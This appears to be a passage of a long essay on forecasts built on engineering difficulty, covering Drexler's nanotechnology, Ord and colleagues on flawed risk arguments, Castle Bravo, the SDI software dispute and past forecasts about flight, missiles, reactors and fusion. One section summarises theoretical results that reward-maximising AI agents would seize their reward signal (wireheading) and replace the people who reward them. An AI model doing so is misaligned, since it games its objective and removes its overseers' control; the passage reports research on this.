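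Living cells give Drexler's proposal less support than they seem to. The physicist Richard Jones, in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, accepts that machines can work at the scale of single molecules, as they do in cells. But in *NanoDebate* (2005) he argues that cells don't prove Drexler's version possible. Cells' machines are floppy and constantly jostled by random molecular motion, whereas Drexler proposed stiff parts like those of ordinary machines. Under Mary Hesse's causal condition for analogies, if biological machines work because they are soft and wet, their success is weak evidence for hard, dry ones.

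### From possible to soon

In the open letter that began the exchange, Drexler quoted Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar distinction in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013). He accepted that physical law allows full molecular manufacturing and thought little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. But he argued that Drexler's method shows only what lies at the end of a long path of intermediate technologies, not how fast people will travel along it. Drexler's conclusions would fit steady progress for a few more centuries, or progress at a tenth of the speed for millennia.

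Hanson guessed that engineers had covered 10 to 30% of the distance in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, without noticeably speeding up, and that one to three centuries remained. At a constant pace, those percentages imply 63 to 243 more years, so the low end of his range should be somewhat lower. The estimate also depends on a constant pace, and a commenter objected that machine intelligence could speed up the work.

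Hanson also criticised Drexler for expecting the change to be sudden. Even if a finished nanofactory could make things very quickly, developing one might be slow. Jet aircraft can circle the world in a day or two, but the first country to industrialise did not acquire them quickly.

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* compares technology to a race in which "the finish line is predictable" but the runners' path and pace are not, and warns that engineers can't accurately predict when a technology will arrive. Yet it also predicts that assemblers will sweep the world "within ten to fifty years", or by 2036 at the latest. When Drexler's exchange with Smalley appeared, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty and disease by the 2020s. That decade is now more than half over, and nobody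 has such tools. This counts against Kurzweil's date, but hardly at all against the claim that assemblers are possible.

Exploratory engineering has had clear successes, though they took decades. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that known physics would let people write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Quantum error correction also went from theory to working hardware.

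### Applying the method to AI

These two examples come from Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard's *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) or from research it cites as a precedent. Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to predict hazards in whole classes of future AI from their mathematical structure, because testing and formal verification applied only to particular existing systems.

The analysis starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable universe that fits its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, so the analysis concerns versions that need only finite computation.

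Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that several kinds of agent built on this model would take direct control of their reward signal. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and stopped eating. Daniel Dewey showed that such agents would tend to replace the people who reward them with a more reliable mechanism. Hibbard showed that an agent could avoid wireheading if it knew something about its environment in advance and pursued, instead of a reward, a goal defined in terms of its own model of the world.

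Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledged that this stretched Drexler's definition a little. The stretch matters because every rocket obeys Tsiolkovsky's equation, but not every AI has to be a reward maximiser. The theorems hold for agents that fit the definitions, so developers must still find out how closely a trained model fits them. Some experts also doubted that AIXI would lead to human-level AI.

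The method identified a problem that developers could look for before they had built a dangerous system. But a prediction that a particular model will have this problem needs testing as much as any other prediction of performance.

### How often theory is wrong

Even a careful argument about what is possible may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters when experts calculate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the experts' argument is sound. The experts have calculated P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The probability that other people need is

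P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly help.

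A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospitals get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

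Ord and colleagues divide mistakes in scientific predictions into errors of calculation, of the model and of the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory, which was much harder to avoid. He calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside it. Exploratory engineers could make the same kind of error, since they also rely on physics that seems well established.

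Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of it. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with around 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, far higher than the risk they were trying to rule out.

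The safety argument for the collider was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion was right even though its reasoning was unsound.

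The chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed, P(X|not A), matters as much as the chance of a flaw and is harder to estimate. For CERN's larger collider, Ord and colleagues calculated that if the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. They saw no good argument for a figure that low. A critic could object that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a danger. Ord and colleagues accept this for dropping a pencil, since nobody knows of any way it could end the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to.

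Independent arguments reduce the problem. A later analysis of CERN's collider argued that any black holes produced there would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and collisions in nature would already have revealed the danger. If they lost their charge, the survival of dense stars showed that they could not consume the Earth quickly. The danger would be real only if all three arguments failed. As with alternative designs, having several arguments helps less if they share a flaw.

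Allowing for error in a risk calculation changes the result most when the calculated risk is tiny. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40 for a disaster at CERN's collider, which is far smaller than any plausible chance that the estimate is wrong. If the calculated risk is 10%, the same allowance barely changes it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those before the *Challenger* shuttle disaster, notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

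Doubt also works in the other direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company calculates a one-in-a-million chance that its safeguards will fail disastrously. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of disaster if it is, the risk is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times the company's figure. Now suppose a pessimist's argument makes disaster 99% likely, but has a 30% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is again 10%. The overall risk is

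0.99 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.72

Distrust of theory therefore raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. It can't turn either argument into evidence for the opposite conclusion.

### Two calculations about bombs

Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. A hot enough explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and if the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air, the reaction might spread around the world. They calculated that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled in 1991 that they had ruled out ignition before the Trinity test.

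A 1946 write-up of the calculation exaggerated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain. For example, it assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted far more readily than was likely. The energy losses still exceeded the gains, though the margin was smaller at temperatures that no bomb then planned could reach. The physicists could do without the actual reaction rate because they only needed to know that nitrogen could not react fast enough to keep burning. Even so, they admitted that some other way of burning remained a distant possibility and recommended more work.

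The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, a compound of lithium. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers' best guess was an explosion of 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT, and they expected at most 8. The actual explosion was 15 megatons.

Most of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, which the designers had expected to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons from the explosion split it and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, so the bomb had much more fuel than they had planned for. Their margin of error did not help because it covered only uncertainty about the reactions they had included, and they had left this one out.

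Bravo was one of a series of tests. Designers had forecast the power of five of the bombs before the series began.

| Test | Best guess (megatons) | Expected range (megatons) | Result (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 | 4–8 | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 | 1.5–7 | 11 |
| Koon | 1 | 0.33–2.5 | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 | 1–6 | 6.9 |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1–2.5 | 1.69 |

Four of the five results fell outside the expected range, three above it and one below. After Bravo, the designers revised their forecasts for the other four tests, and three of those four results fell within the new ranges. This supports premise 3 for performance, although the new ranges were also much wider. The new range for Union was 1 to 18 megatons.

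The ignition calculation was right partly because the problem was easier. The physicists needed only to show that one quantity was larger than another, and they could use pessimistic assumptions throughout. Such assumptions protect much better against wrong numbers than against missing processes, so the calculation would also have failed if the physicists had overlooked an important reaction, as Bravo's designers did.

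The theory behind Koon was also wrong, but the mistake only made the explosion weaker than predicted. The mistake at Bravo contributed to a disaster in which fallout contaminated inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew later died. *Castle Bravo* (2013), a history from the US defence department, identifies a second surprise as the key to the contamination: radioactive debris fell from the upper atmosphere much sooner than expected.

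The authorities did not evacuate the islanders before the test. Afterwards they enlarged the exclusion zone to 570,000 square miles, an area equal to about 1% of the Earth's land. Anyone who distrusted the designers' calculations would have had a reason to clear a larger area before the test.

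## The dispute over missile-defence software in the 1980s

After Castle Bravo, bomb designers could correct their forecasts before the next test. In the 1980s the United States considered building missile-defence software whose first realistic test would be a nuclear war. Some computer scientists argued that nobody could depend on such a system because it is so hard to design something that works on the first try. Others rejected that argument. This dispute is the closest precedent for current arguments about AI.

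In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Planners of the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", proposed to attack Soviet missiles in at least three stages. Weapons in orbit would fire at the missiles during the few minutes their engines burned. More attacks would follow while the warheads coasted through space for 20 to 30 minutes, mixed with decoys. Ground-based rockets would then have as little as 40 seconds to stop any remaining warheads.

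Missile-defence software would have to track every object, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit. One official study estimated that this would take about 10 million instructions, five times as many as the Navy's Aegis ship-defence system used. Engineers could test single sensors and rockets, but they could not stage a mass attack with nuclear explosions and secret Soviet decoys. A real attack would also be over before programmers could correct anything, so the software would have to work the first time it was used in one.

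### Parnas's case

David Parnas had helped develop software for Navy aircraft and did not object to weapons research in general. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel that advised the SDI's managers on computing (Mohr 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985) contains the eight essays he sent with his resignation.

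The argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In a bridge, a small change in load causes a small change in bending, provided every part stays within its normal range. An engineer who has measured a beam under one tonne and under two can therefore predict how it will behave under one and a half. Software lacks this continuity, so a program may handle 1,000 targets and 1,002 correctly but stop at 1,001.

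Testing every case would solve the problem if there were few enough cases. Engineers can do this for the small circuits in a computer chip, and because a chip consists largely of copies of these circuits, they rarely need to test all its combinations. Software seldom has such repetition, and it has vastly more possible states. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study ordered by Congress, illustrates the number of cases with a program that adds two eight-digit numbers. Each number can take about 2 × 10^8 values, counting negatives, so there are about 4 × 10^16 pairs. At one pair a second, testing them all would take 1.3 billion years. A computer that tested a billion pairs a second would finish in about 15 months, but adding a third number would make the test take 200 million times as long.

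Programmers rely on trial and error. According to Parnas, companies release a program when new errors turn up slowly enough to satisfy the managers, rather than when they know it is correct. Users then find more errors, and programmers fix them. The armed forces also debugged software after putting it into use. They flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and during the Vietnam War people wrote debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers.

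Programmers working on the Strategic Defense Initiative would have had to guess what they were defending against, since the Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys up to the day of the attack. The software engineer David Parnas had seen programs cope with equipment failures only when the failures were predictable, rare and independent, the computers had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did little harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear war.

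Parnas considered several proposed remedies, including mathematical proof that a program is correct. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009, however, an Australian team completed a proof for seL4, an operating-system core of almost 9,000 lines. Parnas's other objection, which has held up better, was that a proof shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons.

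This is a better argument than simply pointing out how often programs fail at first, because it names causes of failure and shows that they would also operate in the new system. But it doesn't provide the measured failure rate that the strongest form of the argument from hard engineering needs. If Parnas was right that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions, there were no comparable first tries from which to calculate that rate.

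### No law against reliability

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied the same summer in *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft addressed to two members of Congress. He wrote that no law of computer science rules out reliable programs, even when nobody can test them in wartime conditions. Many existing programs contain sections for emergencies that are too dangerous or expensive to stage. Programmers can test these sections in simulated environments more demanding than the real one, and can prove parts of a program correct. McCarthy accepted that this might take great effort and new techniques, but he thought there was time to develop them alongside the weapons. He also thought that a defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

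McCarthy's best example was the change to electronic switching at AT&T, the American telephone company. According to the draft, AT&T used a program of about 10 million instructions with a more complex structure than SDI's would have. Nobody had tested the program end to end, yet it worked when AT&T turned it on.

Engineers who designed and maintained AT&T's switches gave Congress a less favourable account. In a letter quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment, they wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it first joins the network, despite rigorous tests, and that new software has about one error in every thousand lines. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would start with 10,000 errors. Both accounts may be true, since a network can carry most of its calls despite many errors. Technicians can also put the old switch back if a new one works badly, so the first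 try with a new switch is not critical.

Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist known for a book on why large software projects go wrong, told a Senate committee that programmers could build SDI's software with existing methods. But in his book he warns that the first version of a large system is usually barely usable, and advises managers to plan to throw it away. The two statements are compatible because programmers could discard a first version in peacetime, though they would still need a way to tell whether the second was good enough.

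According to Adams's 1990 thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Brooks asked how good was good enough. A defence that stopped 99.9% of 10,000 warheads would let ten through. Parnas answered that a system is good enough only if its users know with high confidence how good it is.

Solomon Buchsbaum, an AT&T executive, told senators that comparable systems had already demonstrated most of what SDI's battle software would have to do. He considered the telephone network the most relevant of these. The Office of Technology Assessment compared SDI, the telephone network and SAFEGUARD, an earlier American missile defence that was never used in battle.

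| Feature of dependable systems | Telephone network | SAFEGUARD | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use | Yes | No | No |
| Working conditions known in advance | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that cost little | Yes | No | No |
| Requirements that seldom change | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similar earlier systems to learn from | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simple design | Yes | Unclear | Unknown |
| Carefully controlled development | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

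The telephone network shows that programmers can make very complex software dependable. But the network's programmers had the first five advantages in the table, and SDI's programmers would have had none of them.

### A looser design

*Summer Study 1985* (1985), by the Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, was the most constructive reply. The panel's members agreed that the software would contain errors and that nobody could hold a full-scale test short of war, but they thought a different design could make both problems manageable. Contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later. Their designs also stuck too closely to an earlier official study, in which all parts of the system would share information about every object in space.

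The Eastport Study Group preferred to divide the satellites into battle groups that would act mainly on local information, using information from elsewhere when it was available but not depending on it. Two groups might sometimes fire at the same missile, but the panel estimated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20%. Giving up that improvement would allow engineers to test a small part of the system and infer how the whole would perform.

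Military planners already made this kind of inference about nuclear missiles, which nobody had fired all at once. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80% of those missiles to hit their targets in a war, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's.

The inference works only for failures that affect each group independently. If all the groups ran the same software, a decoy that fooled one would probably fool the rest, however well each had done in tests. The Office of Technology Assessment also noted that reliably exchanging a little tracking information takes nearly as complicated a design as exchanging a lot. Loosening the coordination might therefore simplify the software less than the panel hoped.

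Parnas debated the question in public in 1985 with Charles Seitz, who had stayed on the panel. *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) reduced Parnas's position to "We can't test it" and Seitz's to "We can build it", and judged that Seitz had not refuted Parnas. That judgement would be too harsh if applied to the panel's written report, which did propose a way to test the system. However, the report offered no good test for a flaw that every group shared.

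### The official assessment

Parnas and Seitz served on the advisory panel for the 1988 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, but the Office alone was responsible for the conclusions. It found "a significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war, and explained that "significant" meant large enough to take seriously. Catastrophic failure meant a fall to 10% or less of the expected performance. For example, a system expected to destroy 10,000 warheads would have failed catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000.

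The office gave no figure for the probability, and argued that any estimate of the software's dependability would have to be subjective. It added that the software might never be ready for use in a war, because fixing the faults found in one peacetime test might introduce new ones that made it fail the next. SDI officials replied that they could manage the software problems and test the system adequately. They pointed out that the United States had deployed Minuteman missiles and Aegis without testing either as a complete system. Even so, the final report of the *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative* acknowledged gaps between the testing the system needed and the technology its managers expected to have.

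Some newspapers made the forecast sound more definite than it was. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* that the system "likely" would fail catastrophically. A 15% chance of such a failure would be serious in a nuclear war, but it would not make the failure likely.

### What happened later

The United States never built the system as proposed, so nobody directly tested the forecast. Congress did not fund the full programme, the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1993 the government cancelled its main project for interceptors in orbit. These decisions had several causes, including cost, so they are not evidence that the software would have failed.

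The telephone network provided some indirect evidence. On 15 January 1990 a switch in New York developed a minor fault, reset itself and resumed sending calls. Its messages triggered a bug that AT&T had introduced in a software update a few weeks earlier. If two messages reached a neighbouring switch in quick succession, that switch also reset itself, and when it recovered, its messages caused others to reset. All 114 switches in the long-distance network ran the same software, and about half of the calls failed over nine hours.

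This happened in a system that had every advantage listed in the table, which supports Parnas's view that programmers can't rule out serious errors by testing. It also shows how a shared flaw can defeat a design made of separate units, like the one the Eastport group proposed. However, the network never lost 90% of its performance, so this was not a catastrophic failure by the 1988 study's standard. AT&T's engineers also had time to restore the service and correct the program.

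A year later, a missile defence failed in battle. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but its stored value for a tenth was wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to

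3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the computer looked for it in the wrong place. The designers had expected crews to run the system for only a few hours before moving it. Israeli users had already noticed the problem, and the Army had written a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Use and correction were making the software dependable, which is consistent with premise 3, but not quickly enough to protect the soldiers there.

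Later defences have had a mixed record. The main American system against long-range missiles, with interceptors in Alaska and California, hit its target in 12 of 21 tests between 1999 and 2023. Several failures came from hardware, as when an interceptor's warhead did not separate from its rocket. In December 2004, months after the military had begun installing interceptors for real use, a software fault kept a test interceptor in its silo.

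If four interceptors each had the same 57% chance of hitting a warhead, and their failures were independent, at least one would hit with probability

1 − 0.43^4 ≈ 0.97

That is much better than the test record, but a decoy that misled one interceptor might well mislead all four. The tests also involved few targets, and the engineers largely knew the conditions in advance, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a mass attack.

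Shorter-range systems have done better. In April 2024 American warships used the SM-3 interceptor in combat for the first time, and US officials said that it had destroyed several Iranian ballistic missiles. The SM-3 had been through many flight tests, and it works with Aegis, a system that the Navy had used and corrected for decades. Its success contradicts the weakest form of the argument, which rules out a complex weapon working in its first battle, but is consistent with Parnas's version, because the designers had realistic tests and time to correct faults.

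### Whether distrust means failure

The claim that SDI's software could not be trusted is different from the claim that it would not work. Suppose the software had an even chance of working before testing, a working version would always pass the simulated battles, and the simulations would catch only one in five versions with a fatal flaw. Such a low detection rate is plausible because programmers who had never thought of a certain decoy would leave it out of both the simulator and the defence. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 1/0.8 = 1.25, which raises the odds of success from 1:1 to 5:4, or about 56%. The system would probably work, but a 44% chance of failure would be too high for a government to sensibly stake its survival on it.

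Parnas's best argument was that missile-defence software could not be trusted because it could not be tested realistically. In December 1985 he told Congress that the United States could not have confidence in the software, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. He told Mohr in an interview that the worst thing was that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it". He also wrote that systems of this sort could not be built and that most of the money would be wasted, but these claims don't follow from the impossibility of a realistic test. McCarthy was right that no law of computer science shows such systems to be impossible, but a government would still have had no way to know whether its own programmers had succeeded.

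The difference mattered because SDI had two possible purposes. Reagan hoped to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and a country that gave up its missiles for a shield would need to be very sure that the shield worked. Deterrence requires much less certainty. A Soviet planner who thought the defence had a 56% chance of working could not count on a successful attack. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that, if the system passed all its peacetime tests, a future Congress might choose to trust it on this basis. Bowyer reports that Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, argued similarly in 2001 that even a missile defence that didn't work properly would make an enemy think twice.

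The question returned in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered a new national missile shield, which he later named Golden Dome. The plan again includes interceptors in orbit. In May 2025 Trump said the shield would be working by the end of his term, in January 2029, and would stop very close to 100% of missiles.

By late 2026 no interceptor in orbit had faced a real attack. Golden Dome's engineers have some advantages over SDI's. Companies now operate thousands of satellites, so their programmers have corrected many faults in satellite networks through ordinary use. But nobody gets the same practice at fighting off hundreds of missiles with unfamiliar decoys. Individual intercept tests may show that an attacker would have to take Golden Dome seriously, but they can't establish a success rate close to 100% in a mass attack.

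## Past forecasts that rested on engineering difficulty

The United States never built the missile shield that Parnas doubted, so nobody could check his forecast directly. Other sceptics also based forecasts about new technologies on known engineering problems, and those forecasts have been tested. Some were proved wrong within weeks, while others have held up for more than 60 years.

### Newcomb and the flying machine

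Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, thought that known engineering could not produce a useful flying machine. His main reason, given in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be a tiny one, built by a watchmaker and carrying "nothing heavier than an insect". He thought that carrying a person would require a new metal or a new force.

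Newcomb went further in a second article, which Today in Science History dates to 22 October 1903. He wrote that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people on long flights, and he considered this as well proved as any "physical fact" could be. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight eight weeks later. Newcomb reprinted the article in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). By then the Wrights had made a flight of more than half an hour, though few people knew it.

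Newcomb argued partly by analogy. He answered the argument that birds show flight is possible by saying that a man weighs more than any flying bird and that no engine can match muscle controlled by nerves. He expected a flying machine with a broken engine to drop, whereas a steamship floats until help comes. He also compared flight with squaring the circle, which people had attempted since antiquity and mathematicians had finally proved impossible.

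Newcomb's scaling law is correct, but it does not rule out large aircraft. Lift grows with the square of the speed v as well as with wing area, so for a machine of length L

lift ∝ L² × v² and weight ∝ L³

Lift and weight stay in balance if speed grows in proportion to the square root of the machine's length. A machine twice as long must therefore fly about 41% faster, which is an obstacle only if no engine is light and powerful enough.

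Newcomb's argument assumed, without saying so, that he had considered every useful way of combining the materials and engines of 1903. For example, he wanted a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.08 tonnes but is far too floppy. The Wrights did without such a sheet by bracing two cloth-covered wings against each other with struts and wires, like a bridge.

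An aeroplane can glide when its engine stops. People had made thousands of glides by 1903, which let inventors fail at little expense. The engineer Octave Chanute, who encouraged the Wrights, explained in *Chanute Experiments* that he preferred full-sized gliders with someone aboard because models seldom flew twice alike outdoors and carried nobody who could report what had happened. The Wrights learned to control their gliders before they added an engine, so their first powered flight was far from their first try at flying.

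### Bush and the long-range missile

Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile* (Gainor, 2011) traces this forecast and its outcome.

Bush reasoned from the German V-2, which carried a ton of explosive about 200 miles at enormous cost. In a 1949 book, he wrote that this was close to the limit for a single-stage chemical rocket. He added that nobody would trust a scarce and expensive atomic bomb to a complicated, inaccurate missile, and that long-range missiles would "never stand the test of cost analysis".

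Bush's range limit was reasonable for a rocket like the V-2. An intercontinental flight requires a speed of roughly 8 kilometres per second, including losses, and the V-2's exhaust speed was about 2.1. By Tsiolkovsky's equation, a single-stage rocket with that exhaust speed would have to be about 98% propellant. Bush mentioned that several stages would extend the range, at great cost, but, as Gainor notes, he did not mention better fuels. Others were already more hopeful. A 1945 report for the air force, reprinted in a volume by Gorn and von Kármán, lists a "6000-Mile Rocket" among its illustrations.

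The Soviet R-7 and the American Atlas, the first intercontinental missiles, both flew in 1957. Gainor credits them above all to the hydrogen bomb, because it was lighter than early atomic bombs and hundreds of times as powerful. The distance at which a blast destroys a building grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's energy, so a bomb 500 times as powerful can miss by about eight times as far (500^(1/3) ≈ 7.9) and still destroy its target. Bush had assumed, without saying so, that missiles would have to carry warheads like those of 1945.

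Gainor's history makes Bush look less foolish than the quotation alone does. Neither superpower formally approved an intercontinental missile until 1954, and twelve years can fairly count as "many years". His forecast about cost was worse, since by the late 1960s these missiles had become both countries' main means of delivering nuclear weapons. Though cautious about rockets, Bush was too optimistic about ramjets, a simple kind of jet engine that disappointed the armed forces.

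### Rickover's paper reactors

Hyman Rickover led the US Navy reactor programme that put the first nuclear submarine to sea. His *Paper Reactors, Real Reactors* (1953) contrasted "academic" reactors with practical ones. An academic reactor is not being built. It is simple, small, cheap, light and quick to build, and it needs little development. A practical reactor is under construction and behind schedule. It is large, heavy, complicated and very expensive, and it needs immense work on apparently trivial items, particularly corrosion.

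Rickover reasoned by analogy from reactors under construction to reactors on paper. He implicitly assumed that they differ because of the stage each project has reached, rather than the merits of the design, so today's elegant proposal will meet the same troubles once somebody builds it. This is close to the strongest form of the argument from engineering difficulty, except that Rickover gave no failure rate.

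Rickover did not conclude that new reactors would fail. According to Idaho National Laboratory, developers usually tested the principle, then a small prototype, then a demonstration plant, before building at full scale. Rickover skipped the intermediate steps and ordered a full-scale prototype on land in Idaho, which let engineers find faults where they could reach them. The submarine *Nautilus*, launched in January 1954, used a reactor of the same type and worked well.

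Building a full-scale prototype on land first did not make every reactor design succeed. The Naval Submarine League describes a rival reactor, cooled by liquid sodium, that also had a land prototype before it entered service in the submarine *Seawolf* in 1957. The Navy replaced it with a water-cooled reactor within a few years, after trouble with leaks.

Rickover's contrast between paper reactors and practical ones has held up as a forecast of cost and delay. Power Magazine's *Hyman Rickover on Nuclear Designs* applied it to the enthusiasm for molten-salt, thorium and other novel reactors. In a recent example, the American company NuScale planned a plant of small reactors in Idaho, and the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion before the partners cancelled the project in 2023. But forecasters can't use the contrast to decide which proposals to reject, because the successful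 *Nautilus* reactor also began as a paper reactor.

### Nuclear aircraft and fusion power

Gainor reports that in the late 1940s many experts saw great potential in nuclear propulsion for aircraft and missiles. The US government began work on a nuclear bomber in 1946. Two years later, a study group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged nuclear flight feasible but expected it to take about 15 years and cost more than $1 billion.

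President John F. Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft programme in 1961, after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion. He called the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future "still very remote". He was extrapolating from the programme's record. The main problem was weight, because a crew near a reactor needs heavy shielding. A converted bomber had carried a working reactor on 47 flights, but conventional engines powered the plane, and its shielded crew compartment weighed about 11 tons.

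The unstated assumption was that nobody would find a light substitute for the shielding, and nobody has. No crewed aircraft had flown on nuclear power by late 2026. Russia announced in October 2025 that a nuclear-powered cruise missile had flown 14,000 kilometres. If that is true, a reactor can keep an aircraft flying when there is no crew to protect. This would be consistent with Kennedy's forecast but would disprove the claim that nuclear flight is impossible.

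Fusion power has disappointed for even longer. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 1983 Lawrence Lidsky, a fusion researcher at MIT, warned in *The Trouble with Fusion* that the reactors then under development would almost certainly be too expensive and unreliable for commercial use. He compared them with ordinary nuclear reactors, in which coolant flows between thin fuel rods with a large total surface. In a fusion reactor of the usual design, the energy must pass through the wall around the hot fuel, so the machine has to be large for the power it produces. About 80% of the energy comes out as fast neutrons, which damage that wall.

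Lidsky assumed that better materials and designs would not remove these handicaps in time. In December 2022 an American laboratory fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, although the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. By late 2026 no fusion plant was selling electricity, and several companies were aiming to do so around 2030. Some people in the field take the history seriously. In July 2025, for example, a fusion newsletter recirculated Rickover's memo as *A Word to the Wise* (2025).

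### What separates the cases

| Forecast | Hidden premise | Main obstacle | Cheap failures? | Working example in nature? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 1903: known means can't produce practical long-distance flight | He had considered every useful combination | Missing components: a light engine, stiff wings and control | Yes, with gliders | Birds | Wrong within weeks |
| Bush, 1945–49: no intercontinental missile for many years, and never worth the cost | Warheads would stay heavy, scarce and weak | Missing components: a better warhead and rocket | No, but governments paid | None | Wrong after 12 years |
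| Rickover, 1953: real reactors will be late, large and costly | New designs will meet the old troubles | Many small problems | No | Natural reactors, but not power stations | Mostly right |
| Kennedy, 1961: useful nuclear aircraft remote | No light substitute for shielding | Close to a physical limit | No | None | Right so far for crewed aircraft |
| Lidsky, 1983: fusion power too costly and unreliable | Better designs would not come in time | Partly physical, partly missing materials | No | The sun | Right so far |

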